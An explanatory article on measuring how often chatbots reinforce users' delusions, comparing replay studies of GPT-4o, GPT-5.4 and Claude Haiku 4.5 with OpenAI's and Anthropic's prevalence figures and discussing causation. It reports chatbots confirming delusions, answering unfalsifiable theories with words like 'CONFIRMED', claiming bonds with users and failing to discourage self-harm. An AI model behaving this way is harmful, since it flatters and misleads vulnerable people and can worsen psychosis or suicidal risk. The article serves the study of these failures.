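In the last row of the table, the windows for discouraging harm are ones where the chatbot had behaved well. Regression to the mean would therefore lower the rate in the rerun, while a generally safer system would raise it. The rate fell slightly, from 25% to about 22%, but this is weak evidence because the windows come from only a few people and the two behaviours behind the figure moved in different directions. A better check would be to rerun GPT-4o on windows drawn at random, where selection can't cause a drop.

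The rerun also makes newer models' progress look smaller. GPT-5.4 reduced delusional behaviour by 70.6 percentage points compared with the original replies, but about half of that reduction also appears when GPT-4o replaces itself. Compared with the rerun, which is a fairer baseline, GPT-5.4's reduction was 34.7 points (95% interval 27.7 to 41.6). Even this may overstate the improvement somewhat, because the researchers chose the windows largely for GPT-4o's failures. Still, the difference is large, and its direction stayed the same whichever participant the researchers left out.

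### Longer histories and a second look at one model

A window of 20 messages leaves out most of a months-long conversation. To test whether this matters, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 more of the messages that preceded each window. With 350 extra messages, it failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of its replies to users with suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%.

One explanation is that a longer history contains more bad replies for the model to imitate. The researchers adjusted for how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. Each extra 100 messages still raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and claims of a bond with the user by about 6, and lowered discouragement of harm by about 4. There was no clear effect on sycophancy or on facilitating harm. Only long conversations have 350 earlier messages to add, so part of the unadjusted rise could come from shorter conversations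 dropping out of the sample.

Simulations of 16 or 20 turns may therefore miss some of what happens to the heaviest users. They may be more accurate for most people, who never have conversations as long as those users do.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested both in this test and in the one with 30 personas. It confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of replies to the simulated users, and endorsed a delusion in 11.9% of replies in the replayed chats. Neither figure can be taken as the model's general rate, because the graders and definitions differ, and in the replay Claude had to continue from another chatbot's delusional replies, which it might never have written itself.

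As in OpenAI's replays, no user responds to the new replies. If GPT-5.4 gently questions a delusion, the test can't show whether the person would have listened, argued or gone to another chatbot.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic count

The two companies can sample from all their users, which avoids selecting people because they were harmed. But neither has published how often its chatbot reinforces delusions.

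In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania", wording quoted by Irina Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. The estimate depends only on what users write, not on what ChatGPT replies.

OpenAI also cautions that the figures are rough estimates and that its categories overlap, The Decoder reports. About 0.15% of weekly users show signs of emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and about the same share show signs of suicidal thinking, but adding the percentages would count some people twice.

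The 0.07% estimate could be too high or too low. A few false alarms per 10,000 users would account for much of it. A grader may also miss someone with a firm delusion who describes it calmly, as physics or theology. Moore and colleagues had trouble getting their own grader to separate role-play from sincere statements, and they advise caution with any company's percentages that rely on a language model's labels.

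A separate measurement covers how ChatGPT responds to such users. The updated GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards in 92% of difficult test conversations, compared with 27% for the previous version, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. This supports the claim that the update helped on that test.

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated, privacy-preserving analysis to look for "disempowerment potential" in 1.5 million Claude conversations from a single week in December 2025. This includes the risk that a conversation leads the user to a distorted view of reality. Anthropic reports that severe potential for such distortion occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations. In typical cases, according to The Decoder, users presented speculative or unfalsifiable theories and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED"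 or "EXACTLY".

A rate of one in 1,300 means about 1,150 conversations in the sample, so chance hardly affects the estimate. Grading errors could change it a great deal, because if the grader wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,600, about half of the 1,150 would be false alarms. The data also come from a single week in December, which may be unusual.

The definition is both wider and narrower than delusion reinforcement. It can include a user who has an eccentric theory about the stock market but is not ill, but it can miss a delusion that builds up over dozens of separate conversations, none of which looks severe. It also concerns potential effects, so a flagged conversation may not have changed the user's beliefs.

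### Why the figures do not contradict each other

| Source | Who was sampled | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aquilina and colleagues | 30 invented personas | Replies that confirm a delusion | Under 5% to 61%, depending on the model |
| Moore and colleagues, donated chats | 19 people who reported harm | Chatbot messages with sycophancy | Over 70% |
| Moore and colleagues, *DelusionEval* | Selected windows from 18 people's chats | Original replies with delusional behaviour | 86.2% |
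| The same, GPT-4o rerun | The same windows | New replies with delusional behaviour | 50.3% |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT users active in a given week | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| Anthropic | Claude conversations in one week | Conversations with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | About 0.08% |

In the prevalence formula, OpenAI's figure is a weight *w*, the share of users with certain symptoms. The simulations measure a conditional rate *r* for invented people, and the replay measures one for selected moments. Anthropic's figure is closest to a prevalence, which combines *w* and *r*. It almost equals OpenAI's figure, but this is a coincidence, since Anthropic's is based on conversations and OpenAI's on people, and only Anthropic's depends on what the chatbot replied.

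A single chatbot could produce the whole range of rates. Suppose it has a million conversations in a week, 1,000 of them with someone who has delusional ideas, and it reinforces the delusion in 500 of those. A company will report 0.1% if it counts conversations in which the user expresses delusional ideas, and 0.05% if it counts those in which the chatbot reinforces them. A researcher who simulates users with delusional ideas perfectly realistically will measure 50%, and one who collects the ten conversations that ended worst may well find reinforcement in all of them.

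Multiplying OpenAI's 0.07% by one of the conditional rates would not give the prevalence of delusion reinforcement, because neither the 30 personas nor the 18 people in *DelusionEval* are a sample of the 0.07%.

### Whether the chatbot caused the delusion

None of these sources measures how often a chatbot causes a delusion or makes one worse. *An Echo Chamber of One* notes that a causal relationship has not yet been established. Aquilina and colleagues write that their results cannot show whether such replies would worsen a real person's psychosis. The donated chats came without diagnoses or medical follow-up.

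Some of the people in OpenAI's 0.07% would have had the same symptoms without ChatGPT, because people with psychosis use chatbots too. ChatGPT may have made others worse, and a few may have sought help because of it. The estimate doesn't show how many people are in each group.

Published cases can't settle the question either. They include a disproportionate number of people with a first episode of psychosis, according to *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*. That could be because chatbots cause new illness, or because doctors and newspapers are more likely to report a first breakdown in a previously healthy person. Psychiatric records avoid some of this selection. Moore and colleagues report that Olsen and colleagues searched a large set of case notes and found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed them. Such notes can establish that a patient used a chatbot and got worse,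 but not whether the patient would have got worse without it.

To estimate that, researchers would have to compare similar people with different exposure to a chatbot and follow them over time. A company could do part of this when it releases an update, by giving the new version to a random half of its users first and comparing how many in each half later show signs of psychosis. This would measure the difference between the two versions, not the full effect of using a chatbot. If 0.07% of users show signs under the old version and the new one lowers this by a tenth, the company would need more than two million users in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the change.
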